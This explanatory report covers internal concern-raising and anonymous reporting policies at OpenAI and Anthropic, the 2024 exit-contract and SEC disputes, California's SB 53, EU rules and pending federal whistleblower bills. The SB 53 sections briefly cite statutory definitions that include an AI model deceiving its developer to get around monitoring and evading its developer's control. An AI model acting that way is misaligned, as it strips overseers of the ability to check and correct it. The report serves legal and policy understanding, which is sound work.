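# Internal concern-raising and anonymous reporting policies at frontier AI developers

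## What internal concern-raising policies are and where they came from

An internal concern-raising policy is a company's set of written rules on how the people who work there can report that something has gone wrong. The rules cover who may report, what they may report, who receives the report, what the recipient must do, and how the company will treat the person who reported. Large companies have long had such rules for fraud and harassment. Rules for reports about the safety of AI models are newer and mostly concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

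Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI developer learns that another team skipped a safety test that the company's own rules require before release. The model is already on sale. Nobody has been harmed, and the company may have broken no law. She can tell her manager, who may have approved the release, write to a compliance officer under her own name, or fill in a web form that doesn't ask for her name. She can also go to a government agency or a journalist.

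### The basic terms

Employees who report a problem inside the company reach people who understand the technical context and can fix it quickly, though some of those people will also have a stake in the answer. An outside authority has less at stake but also knows less, and it may have no power to act if no law covers the matter. In its Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026, OpenAI (2026) encourages staff to use internal channels first but adds that they are free to go to an outside authority without telling the company. The same policy treats leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct. Outsiders tend to call all of these routes whistleblowing, but the companies avoid the word in their policy titles. Anthropic, for example, calls its policy the "RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy".

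The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it and promises to limit who else finds out, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who wrote it. Companies usually take anonymous reports through a reporting line, a web form or telephone service run by an outside vendor. OpenAI calls its own the Integrity Line. Such a line can carry messages in both directions, so investigators can ask the sender questions without knowing who it is. The contents of a report can still narrow down who wrote it. If only four people knew that a test never ran, their manager can infer that one of them sent the report, even if the web form records nothing about the sender. Those four people are the report's anonymity set, meaning everyone who could have written it, given the available evidence.

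Policies of this kind generally protect reports made in good faith. OpenAI's definition requires only a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, so a report can qualify even if it turns out to be wrong. Retaliation is adverse treatment of someone for raising a concern or helping an investigation, and it ranges from dismissing them to quietly isolating them.

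### Safety frameworks and unregulated risks

The rule that the other team broke would most likely be in a safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and first published it in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework. Under earlier versions of the RSP, Anthropic tested its models for capabilities such as giving serious help with biological weapons. If a model reached one of the policy's capability thresholds, the company had to meet stricter standards for security and for safeguards against misuse. A rewrite in February 2026 centred the policy on published safety goals and reports on the level of risk.

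Failing to follow such a framework is noncompliance, and it can be undramatic. In its running log of changes to the RSP, Anthropic (2023) acknowledged in October 2024 several lapses from the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which may well be right. Still, an outsider would have had great difficulty spotting them, and a regulator would have had little reason to look.

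In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. They added that the companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and have only weak duties to share it. Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that dangers may appear while a company is still using a model only internally, when its staff are the people most likely to notice them.

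The argument is weaker, though, when staff disagree with a judgment about risk. An investigator can check a report of embezzlement against a rule, but if someone reports that a launch is too risky, the company can answer that it weighed the risk and reached a different conclusion. OpenAI tells its staff that disagreement alone does not show that anything went wrong if the people who made a decision meant well, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. Transformer noted that executives also fear a loose definition of whistleblowing would make their companies unmanageable or give staff permission to release trade secrets. An engineer who believes that the team correctly ran a test that measured the wrong thing is therefore in a much harder position than one who reports a skipped test, because she can't point to a broken rule.

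### From unpublished channels to published policies

By May 2024 Anthropic had a policy that let employees anonymously report concerns about its handling of the RSP to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who by default receives and investigates such reports. The company mentioned the policy in one sentence of a long review of its experience with the RSP but did not publish the text. One employee described it as two pages with a link to an outside reporting platform. The channel covered only the RSP, and the executive who received the reports was also responsible for the RSP.

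OpenAI opened the Integrity Line in April 2024. When announcing its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) described the line as a 24-hour service for staff who would rather not raise concerns with a manager, human resources, compliance or the legal department.

Within weeks, a different set of OpenAI documents drew far more attention. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported on the agreement that the company asked departing employees to sign. According to her report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), the agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for life, and even acknowledging that it existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned as pay. Piper wrote that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

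Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X the next day. In his statement, which appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he conceded that the clause existed, claimed he had not known about it, and denied that the company had ever taken anyone's vested equity. Executives took questions from staff on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). A day later, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. The company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from old ones. It kept an exception, which Quartz quoted, for cases where both sides had promised not to disparage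 each other.

The dispute over exit contracts was directly relevant to internal reporting. An employee who had raised a safety concern, got nowhere and resigned would have had to choose between talking about it and keeping a large part of her pay. While that clause was in force, OpenAI's internal channels were almost the only place where she could speak without risking that pay.

The Right to Warn letter followed on 4 June. Eleven of its thirteen signatories came from OpenAI, and six of those eleven withheld their names, four of them while still working there. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed it. The signatories called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

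1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, nor punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will facilitate a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise such concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
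4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The word "verifiably" matters because any company can promise not to look for the author of an anonymous report, and an engineer deciding whether to file one cannot check that promise. The signatories seem to have wanted a process whose anonymity she could check for herself, though they did not specify how it would work. Saunders, one of the signatories, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the principles should allow people to address concerns without having to trust the company to handle them alone.

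The letter's signatories also accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it before going public, but said that until then staff should remain free to speak to anyone. OpenAI's reply, which appears in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a safety committee of board members and company safety leaders. This met the request only in part. Callers could withhold their names, but the hotline was the company's own, and the letter's second principle also called for a route to regulators and an independent body.

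In July the argument moved from what former staff could say in public to what anyone at OpenAI could tell the government. Lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets. They followed it on 1 July with a letter to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, to press for an immediate investigation, according to Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, the lawyer handling the case. The letter became public on 13 July. An SEC rule prohibits companies from impeding people who want to talk to the agency about possible securities violations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) noted. Kohn's firm alleged four violations in OpenAI's agreements, which it set out in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure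 Agreements* (2024):

- non-disparagement clauses with no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- a duty to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- a duty to keep secret agreements that themselves contained violations;
- a waiver of the payments that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

The firm wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company, and make it inform past and current staff of their rights. The firm's claims were allegations, and Transformer later reported that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to stop staff from going to regulators. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Senator Charles Grassley asked whether the company had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and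 whether OpenAI had let them (Grassley, 2024).

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. It was the first frontier developer to publish such a policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for companies to do this. The three-page policy told staff that they could go to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, and that nothing prohibited them from reporting to the SEC or other agencies (OpenAI, 2024). The statement about outside agencies addressed the central charge in the complaint, although the complaint concerned contracts, which a policy does not by itself change. Transformer's writer wondered how much of the policy was public relations, given that it came out after the dispute. The timing makes some connection likely but does not establish OpenAI's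 motive.

Anthropic published its own policy in December 2025, a little over two months after California enacted SB 53, which among other things requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel. AIWI pointed out that the policy covered only suspected noncompliance with the RSP. Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not made public.

Both companies revised their texts within weeks. OpenAI's new version, dated 12 January 2026, is thirteen pages long, including an appendix of about four pages with country-specific rules. It separates misconduct from AI Safety Concerns, which are good-faith worries that the company's AI could harm customers, third parties or society. Anthropic released its revision to staff in February and to the public on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might breach the RSP.

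| Date | Company | Version | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| By May 2024 | Anthropic | Internal text, two pages, unpublished | Noncompliance with the RSP |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | First published text, 3 pages | Misconduct, including breaches of AI safety law or company policy; the responsible teams deal with complaints about business decisions |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | First published text | Suspected noncompliance with the RSP |
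| 12 January 2026 | OpenAI | Revised text, 13 pages | Misconduct, and AI Safety Concerns whether or not anyone broke a rule |
| February 2026, public on 24 March | Anthropic | Revised text, in line with RSP version 3.0 | Noncompliance with the RSP, with a route for informal questions |

In early July 2026 these were still the versions on both companies' websites. Anthropic has kept revising the framework behind its policy, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no policy of this kind when AIWI checked in January. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say it punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the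 company's commitment to safety* (2026).

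## What the law requires of an internal reporting channel

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their first policies before any law set requirements for channels for reporting AI safety concerns. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has done so since it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*). Its reporting duties are in a short chapter of the Labor Code near the end of *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), and a policy writer in California has to start with that chapter. European law adds deadlines, and Congress may still change who is protected.

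### Which developers SB 53 binds

Under the statute, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

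Every frontier developer must notify covered employees of their rights and may not silence or punish those who report. Only large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, so a start-up with little revenue does not have to run one, even if it trains a very big model.

It is less clear which companies these are, because developers seldom disclose how much computing they use. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. Anthropic had already said the bill would govern it, in a letter of support reproduced in the Assembly's floor analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). Newer models may well have added companies to LawAI's list.

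### What staff may report

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a violation of its transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

The transparency rules require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it, so a large developer that breaks its own framework now breaks California law. An engineer there who reports that another team skipped a required safety test would probably be reporting a legal violation, provided that the test is part of the framework the company published under the Act. An employee can likewise report a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, or a failure to notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days. For large developers, this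 closes part of the gap that the Right to Warn signatories complained of in 2024, when breaking a safety framework usually broke no law.

A danger that involves no violation is much harder to fit into the statute. The developer's activities must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

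- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. According to LawAI, a risk of 49 deaths does not meet the definition, and a risk of several hundred deaths spread over separate incidents may not either. LawAI also concluded that a cyberattack that a person directs falls outside the definition, whatever its size.

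Winshell (2025) went further in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press. He reported that, apart from predictions of catastrophe, employees are protected only once a safety problem has caused injury or death, and a table in the article marks SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. The statute doesn't support that reading. Its definition of a critical safety incident refers to actual harm, but the whistleblower chapter uses that definition to determine which employees are covered. Those employees may report dangers that have not yet caused harm, and violations, such as a skipped test, that have hurt no one.

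Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy had a better point when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball. Reasonable cause requires much less than the proof she described, but an engineer who finds a serious flaw can rarely tell whether it would injure 20 people or 60. For the same reason, LawAI expects the threshold to deter people from reporting.

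### Who counts as a covered employee

The statute defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that causes injury or property loss. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

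On any sensible reading, the law covers a risk evaluator who tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because assessing that risk is her job. She can report a danger even if no one has broken a rule, and a large developer must let her do so anonymously.

It is less clear whether the law covers a product engineer who builds chatbot features. LawAI noted that a broad reading could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, since the law's list includes weight theft, while a narrow one might cover only the team that handles catastrophic risk. Its lawyers think most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely to qualify, but a court may have to decide. An engineer who maintains the filters against misuse would have a good argument for being covered, while one who designs the payment page would have almost none.

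Even an engineer outside the definition has some protection. California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate it. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for reports about SB 53 itself, so she is protected if she reports the skipped test. Neither provision protects her if she reports that the team ran every required test and the model is dangerous anyway.

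Both provisions protect only employees, so self-employed contractors who attack models to find their weaknesses are the least protected. This exclusion is serious because developers often hire contractors for such testing. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she counts as an employee.

A company can open its channel to more people than the statute requires. OpenAI's policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. AIWI inferred from the lack of any restriction on the anonymous channel that OpenAI regards all its employees as covered by the statute. That inference seems generous, because a company can open a channel to everyone without conceding that everyone has the statutory rights that go with it.

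### How the definition became narrow

An earlier California Legislature analysis described the bill as protecting "employees and contractors", and according to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers. Lawmakers replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. That list omits the restriction to employees responsible for critical safety incidents, which appears further down in the committee's description of the bill. The floor analysis's summary of major provisions still referred simply to "an employee", so a legislator who read only the summaries could easily have missed the restriction.

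The expert group Governor Gavin Newsom convened had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The Signals Network, which supports technology-industry whistleblowers, had backed an early draft but called the narrower scope concerning.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the result to the San Francisco Public Press. He argued that protecting a wider group could lead more people to use the protections unfairly, and said the sponsors took seriously the developers' wish to protect trade secrets and avoid public disputes. Business groups had wanted the whole section removed. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued in the floor analysis that existing law already covered AI, and that tying protection to illegal acts gives everyone a clear standard. They added that researchers often disagree about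 what counts as a risk.

SB 53's limits on disclosure weaken Gandhi's point about trade secrets. The law protects reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company, but not leaks to the press, and it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Covering contractors would have let more people report to those same recipients. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, emphasised that it protects reports of safety practices that may be legal. He told the paper that he couldn't recall the reasons for the late changes, and in November 2025 he had no plans to amend the law.

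### What the channel must do

A large developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report anonymously. The statute does not define "reasonable," require an outside vendor, set a deadline for finishing an investigation, or specify how independent the investigator must be. Its firmer requirements concern what happens after a report arrives.

The company must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. To do that for an anonymous reporter, it needs a channel that carries messages both ways.

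At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. LawAI considers this the channel's most important feature because it lets the board see how management treats the reports. The duty to share does not apply to an officer or director whom a covered employee has accused of wrongdoing. This exception does not mention the accused person's close colleagues, or a powerful manager who is neither an officer nor a director. Sharing reports this widely also makes it more likely that someone will guess who wrote one. The statute does not specify whether the company may remove identifying details first, and a careful policy would settle that.

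The policy writer also has to choose recipients carefully, because SB 53's own protection covers a report to someone with authority over the employee, or to "another covered employee" who can investigate or correct the problem. On a literal reading, a compliance officer with no responsibility for safety incidents might not qualify. Section 1102.5 has no such restriction, but it covers only violations of law. A company could remove the doubt by giving recipients formal responsibility for addressing these risks.

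Frontier developers of any size must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. They can do this by displaying a notice in the workplace at all times, with equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by sending a written notice at least once a year and making sure each covered employee acknowledges it.

A covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information shows a danger or a violation, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. LawAI pointed out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, suffer retaliation, and have no claim under SB 53 because her belief was honest but poorly founded. A company can close this gap by promising in its policy to protect every report made in good faith, though the promise may not be legally binding.

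If a retaliation dispute reaches court, the employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in what the company did to her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can award her attorney's fees. It can also grant an injunction while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to grant one.

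SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million applies to failures to publish, report or follow a framework, but not to failure to run a reporting channel. LawAI puts the maximum fine for breaking the Labor Code's whistleblower provisions at $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenues above $500 million. That leaves lawsuits as the main deterrent, and they are a poor way to enforce some duties. For example, an anonymous reporter who never received a monthly update might be able to sue, but she would risk revealing her identity.

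### Deadlines and scope under European law

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive (2019/1937), which applies to employers in general, requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up an internal channel that keeps the reporter's identity confidential. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow it up, and give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Each member state decides whether companies have to accept anonymous reports. A developer with staff in both California and the EU therefore has to provide the anonymity required by California law and meet the EU's deadlines.

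The Directive also protects many more people. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, board members and volunteers, among others. The contractor whom California law leaves out would be protected under the Directive if her report concerned a breach it covers.

Those breaches must fall within listed areas of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act extended the Directive to infringements of that Act, with a general starting date of 2 August 2026. Before then, an employee's report about a model had to concern another listed area, such as product safety or data protection. Employees can now report, for example, that a developer failed to carry out a risk assessment that the Act requires for the most capable general-purpose models. The Directive still doesn't cover dangers that breach none of the listed laws, although OpenAI's appendix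 protects good-faith reports when it is unclear whether the law applies.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 and signed by both OpenAI and Anthropic, lists signs of a healthy risk culture. They include informing workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and making that policy easy to find, for example by publishing it on the company's website.

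### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, relies on existing state law to protect employees, the San Francisco Public Press reported. The existing law covers people who reasonably believe an activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. According to LawAI, it also protects contractors and can apply when only one person is in danger. A product engineer in New York who reports a dangerous but legal release therefore has a stronger claim than a colleague in San Francisco.

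No comparable federal protection exists for private-sector AI workers. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The bill would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger, with no threshold of 50 casualties. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) pointed out that federal law has used this standard for decades and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. They added that the bill would protect internal as well as external reports and bar companies from making staff agree in advance to private arbitration.

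Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment added contractors, while Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the original bill as already covering them. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

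Another proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, could limit the Californian rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it in June 2026, with its own whistleblower protections. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so the effect on its channel duties would depend on whether a court treated them as rules on model development or as ordinary labour law.

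### The published policies against SB 53

A developer can meet most of SB 53's duties without mentioning them in its policy. When AIWI compared OpenAI's January 2026 text with the statute, it found several commitments missing but acknowledged that OpenAI might be carrying them out anyway. AIWI also treated permanent display and yearly notice as one combined duty, although the statute accepts either. It credited OpenAI with promising an update within 30 days, but the policy promises this only for misconduct reports. For an AI Safety Concern, the category most likely to involve catastrophic risk, the policy promises an anonymous reporter only that Compliance will follow up and tell them when the review has ended.

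Anthropic's published policy covers only the RSP. The channel that SB 53 requires must also accept reports of catastrophic dangers that the RSP permits and of other violations of the Act, such as a late incident report. Anthropic may accept these reports under its unpublished policies, so the published policy's narrow scope is not evidence of a breach. But an employee can't tell from the published policy alone where to send such a report.

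In the table, "absent" describes OpenAI's text and implies nothing about whether the company does the thing in practice.

| SB 53 duty | What OpenAI's policy provides | In the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not block or punish protected reports | Bans retaliation; staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company | Present |
| Anonymous internal process | The Integrity Line, spoken or written, open to all personnel | Present |
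| Accept reports of catastrophic danger and of violations of the Act | Accepts AI Safety Concerns and reports of illegal conduct | Present, and wider than the statute |
| Monthly updates to the reporter | For misconduct, one update within 30 days and word of the outcome; for AI Safety Concerns, notice when the review ends | Recurring updates absent |
| Quarterly sharing with officers and directors | Escalation to senior leadership or board committees, case by case | Quarterly schedule absent |
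| No duty to share with an accused officer or director | A check for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report | Specific exception absent |
| Notice of rights, by permanent display or yearly written notice | Mentions the Attorney General's hotline and links to the Act | Either form of notice absent |

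## Deciding what can be reported: rule violations and wider safety concerns

SB 53 sets the minimum that a large developer must let its staff report. The company decides what else to accept, and this is the most important choice in the policy because it determines whether a concern leads to an investigation, a discussion or nothing.

Anthropic's published policy covers only violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI also accepts safety concerns that involve no rule violation, and it treats some rule violations as safety concerns, which follow a gentler procedure.

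### Anthropic's policy: breaches of the RSP

Anthropic covers other violations of law and other misconduct in unpublished policies. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called the relation between those policies and the published text "a bit confusing". In July 2026, the whistleblowing passage in Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages on how the company meets its voluntary commitments, was a single paragraph that did not include the text of any broader policy.

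That paragraph lists three channels: an emergency system for incidents in which someone may be using Anthropic's services to cause harm, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected violations of the RSP. Anthropic mentions confidentiality protections for all three but anonymity only for the last. On this description, an engineer who wants to remain anonymous can report only suspected RSP violations, unless one of the unpublished policies provides another anonymous channel.

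The company had described its arrangements much more broadly a few weeks before it published the policy, in its answers to a survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, offered five categories of concern and asked which ones each company's policy explicitly covered. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ticked all five:

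- violations of law;
- violations of the company's safety framework;
- credible safety concerns that may not violate any policy;
- pressure to compromise safety standards or suppress concerns;
- misleading communications about what the company's AI can do.

xAI ticked only violations of law. The text that Anthropic then published covers one of the five. Its survey answers probably described several internal policies together, but outsiders have no way to check how the unpublished ones treat a concern that breaks no rule.

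Since the published policy depends on the RSP, its reach depends on what the RSP requires, and that is less than a new employee might assume. In version 3.4, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It can't breach the recommendations, because it does not commit to following them alone. Nor is it noncompliance to miss a target in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned safety improvements, because Anthropic describes these as public goals and "not hard commitments". Many of the firm duties that remain concern procedure and publication. For example, Anthropic must:

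- publish a Risk Report, an account of the dangers its models pose and the safeguards in place, every three to six months;
- share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees;
- keep its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as the present ones;
- get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the board, when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the same dangers anyway.

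An investigator could check a report about any of these fairly easily.

California law also holds Anthropic to a framework other than the RSP, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53. The RSP remains a voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the current RSP. A team that skipped a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks might therefore violate the compliance framework, and with it state law, without violating the RSP. Yet Anthropic has published a reporting policy only for the RSP.

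### OpenAI's policy: misconduct and safety concerns

OpenAI defines misconduct as conduct that breaks law, regulation or company policy, or that endangers health and safety at work. Its examples for AI are narrower, covering violations of law and "intentional violations" of its own policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI.

An AI Safety Concern does not require a rule violation or a minimum number of casualties. OpenAI's examples include biased or misleading outputs that could cause harm, features that could enable fraud, weak safeguards against known misuse, new capabilities that bring new risks, and noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The most natural reading is that a breach of the framework is misconduct if intentional and a safety concern if not. The general definition of misconduct includes any violation of company policy, which suggests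 that unintentional breaches are also misconduct, but lawyers usually prefer specific wording to general wording when the two conflict.

How OpenAI handles a report depends largely on its label. For a report of misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy, and discipline may follow. When someone raises an AI Safety Concern, the Compliance team and subject experts ask whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. So if a team breaches the Preparedness Framework by accident, nobody is responsible for establishing that it did.

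Accidental breaches may be the most common kind. The lapses that Anthropic admitted in 2024 included late tests and weak testing methods, and nothing in the company's account suggests bad intent. Anthropic promises to investigate every report of noncompliance with the RSP, whether or not the breach was deliberate, while similar lapses at OpenAI would get only a review.

Intent is also what a reporter is least likely to know. The engineer can see that the test never ran, but the reason is in someone else's head or messages. OpenAI encourages staff to report even when they are unsure whether something is misconduct, so she does not have to decide that herself. But compliance then has to choose a procedure, and if it chooses according to intent, it must guess the intent before anyone has gathered the facts.

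OpenAI introduced this difficulty in January 2026, when it added the word "intentional". The October 2024 policy listed violations of company policies on AI safety among the concerns staff might raise, without requiring intent. In other respects the old text was narrower. Its passage on investigations referred to law, regulation and the Employee Handbook, and OpenAI sent concerns about research plans or product launches to the teams responsible for them. AIWI had criticised that version because staff could not tell what would trigger an independent investigation, and it considers the new category only a partial solution.

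Staff may be able to report an accidental breach of the Preparedness Framework as misconduct, despite the word "intentional". OpenAI's misconduct category includes violations of law regardless of motive, and an accidental breach is a violation of law if the framework is part of what OpenAI publishes to comply with SB 53. OpenAI's policy has no rule for this overlap, so an engineer who wants an investigation would be wise to cite the statute in her report.

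### Five reports under both policies

The table sets out where five reports would probably go under the two published texts.

| What the engineer reports | Anthropic's published policy | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| A team skipped a required evaluation | Covered if the RSP requires it | Investigation if deliberate or unlawful, otherwise a review |
| The company followed its framework, but a threshold is too lax | Not covered | Review |
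| A model behaves dangerously in a way that no rule mentions | Not covered | Review |
| The right people approved a release on poor data | Doubtful | Review; investigation if someone deliberately broke a policy by misleading them |
| The company removed a commitment from its framework | Not covered, unless it skipped a step in making the change | Review |

Even skipping an evaluation is a less obvious violation than it used to be, because early versions of the RSP set a timetable for testing and the current version does not. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It must still publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, so releasing such a model with no analysis would clearly break the policy. But if it skipped one of ten planned tests,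 the engineer could cite little beyond its promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk.

At OpenAI, a review might well deal with the skipped test even if nobody investigated, because competent reviewers should notice that the people who approved the release lacked information they needed. The company could then run the test, but it would have no finding that a team had broken the framework.

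A threshold that is too lax is a harder case for both companies. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the RSP's threshold for AI that automates AI research crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically while overall progress stayed level or slowed for other reasons. It argued that there could then be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. An engineer might reasonably object that this leaves a dangerous capability below the threshold. She could not report it as noncompliance, because the company would be applying its own rule correctly.

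She could raise the point when Anthropic asks staff for comments on a draft Risk Report. The comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the report, and afterwards to the board and the Trust. A disagreement about risk can therefore reach the directors without anyone alleging a breach. But under the RSP, Anthropic promises anonymity only for reports of noncompliance, so she might have to put her name to the criticism.

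At OpenAI, she could report a lax threshold anonymously as an AI Safety Concern. The reviewers would then ask who set the threshold and what they knew at the time. If the appropriate people set it with adequate information, Compliance can close the matter as a policy decision, even if the threshold is wrong. Her best hope would be for the reviewers to escalate the question to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, or to the board's safety committee.

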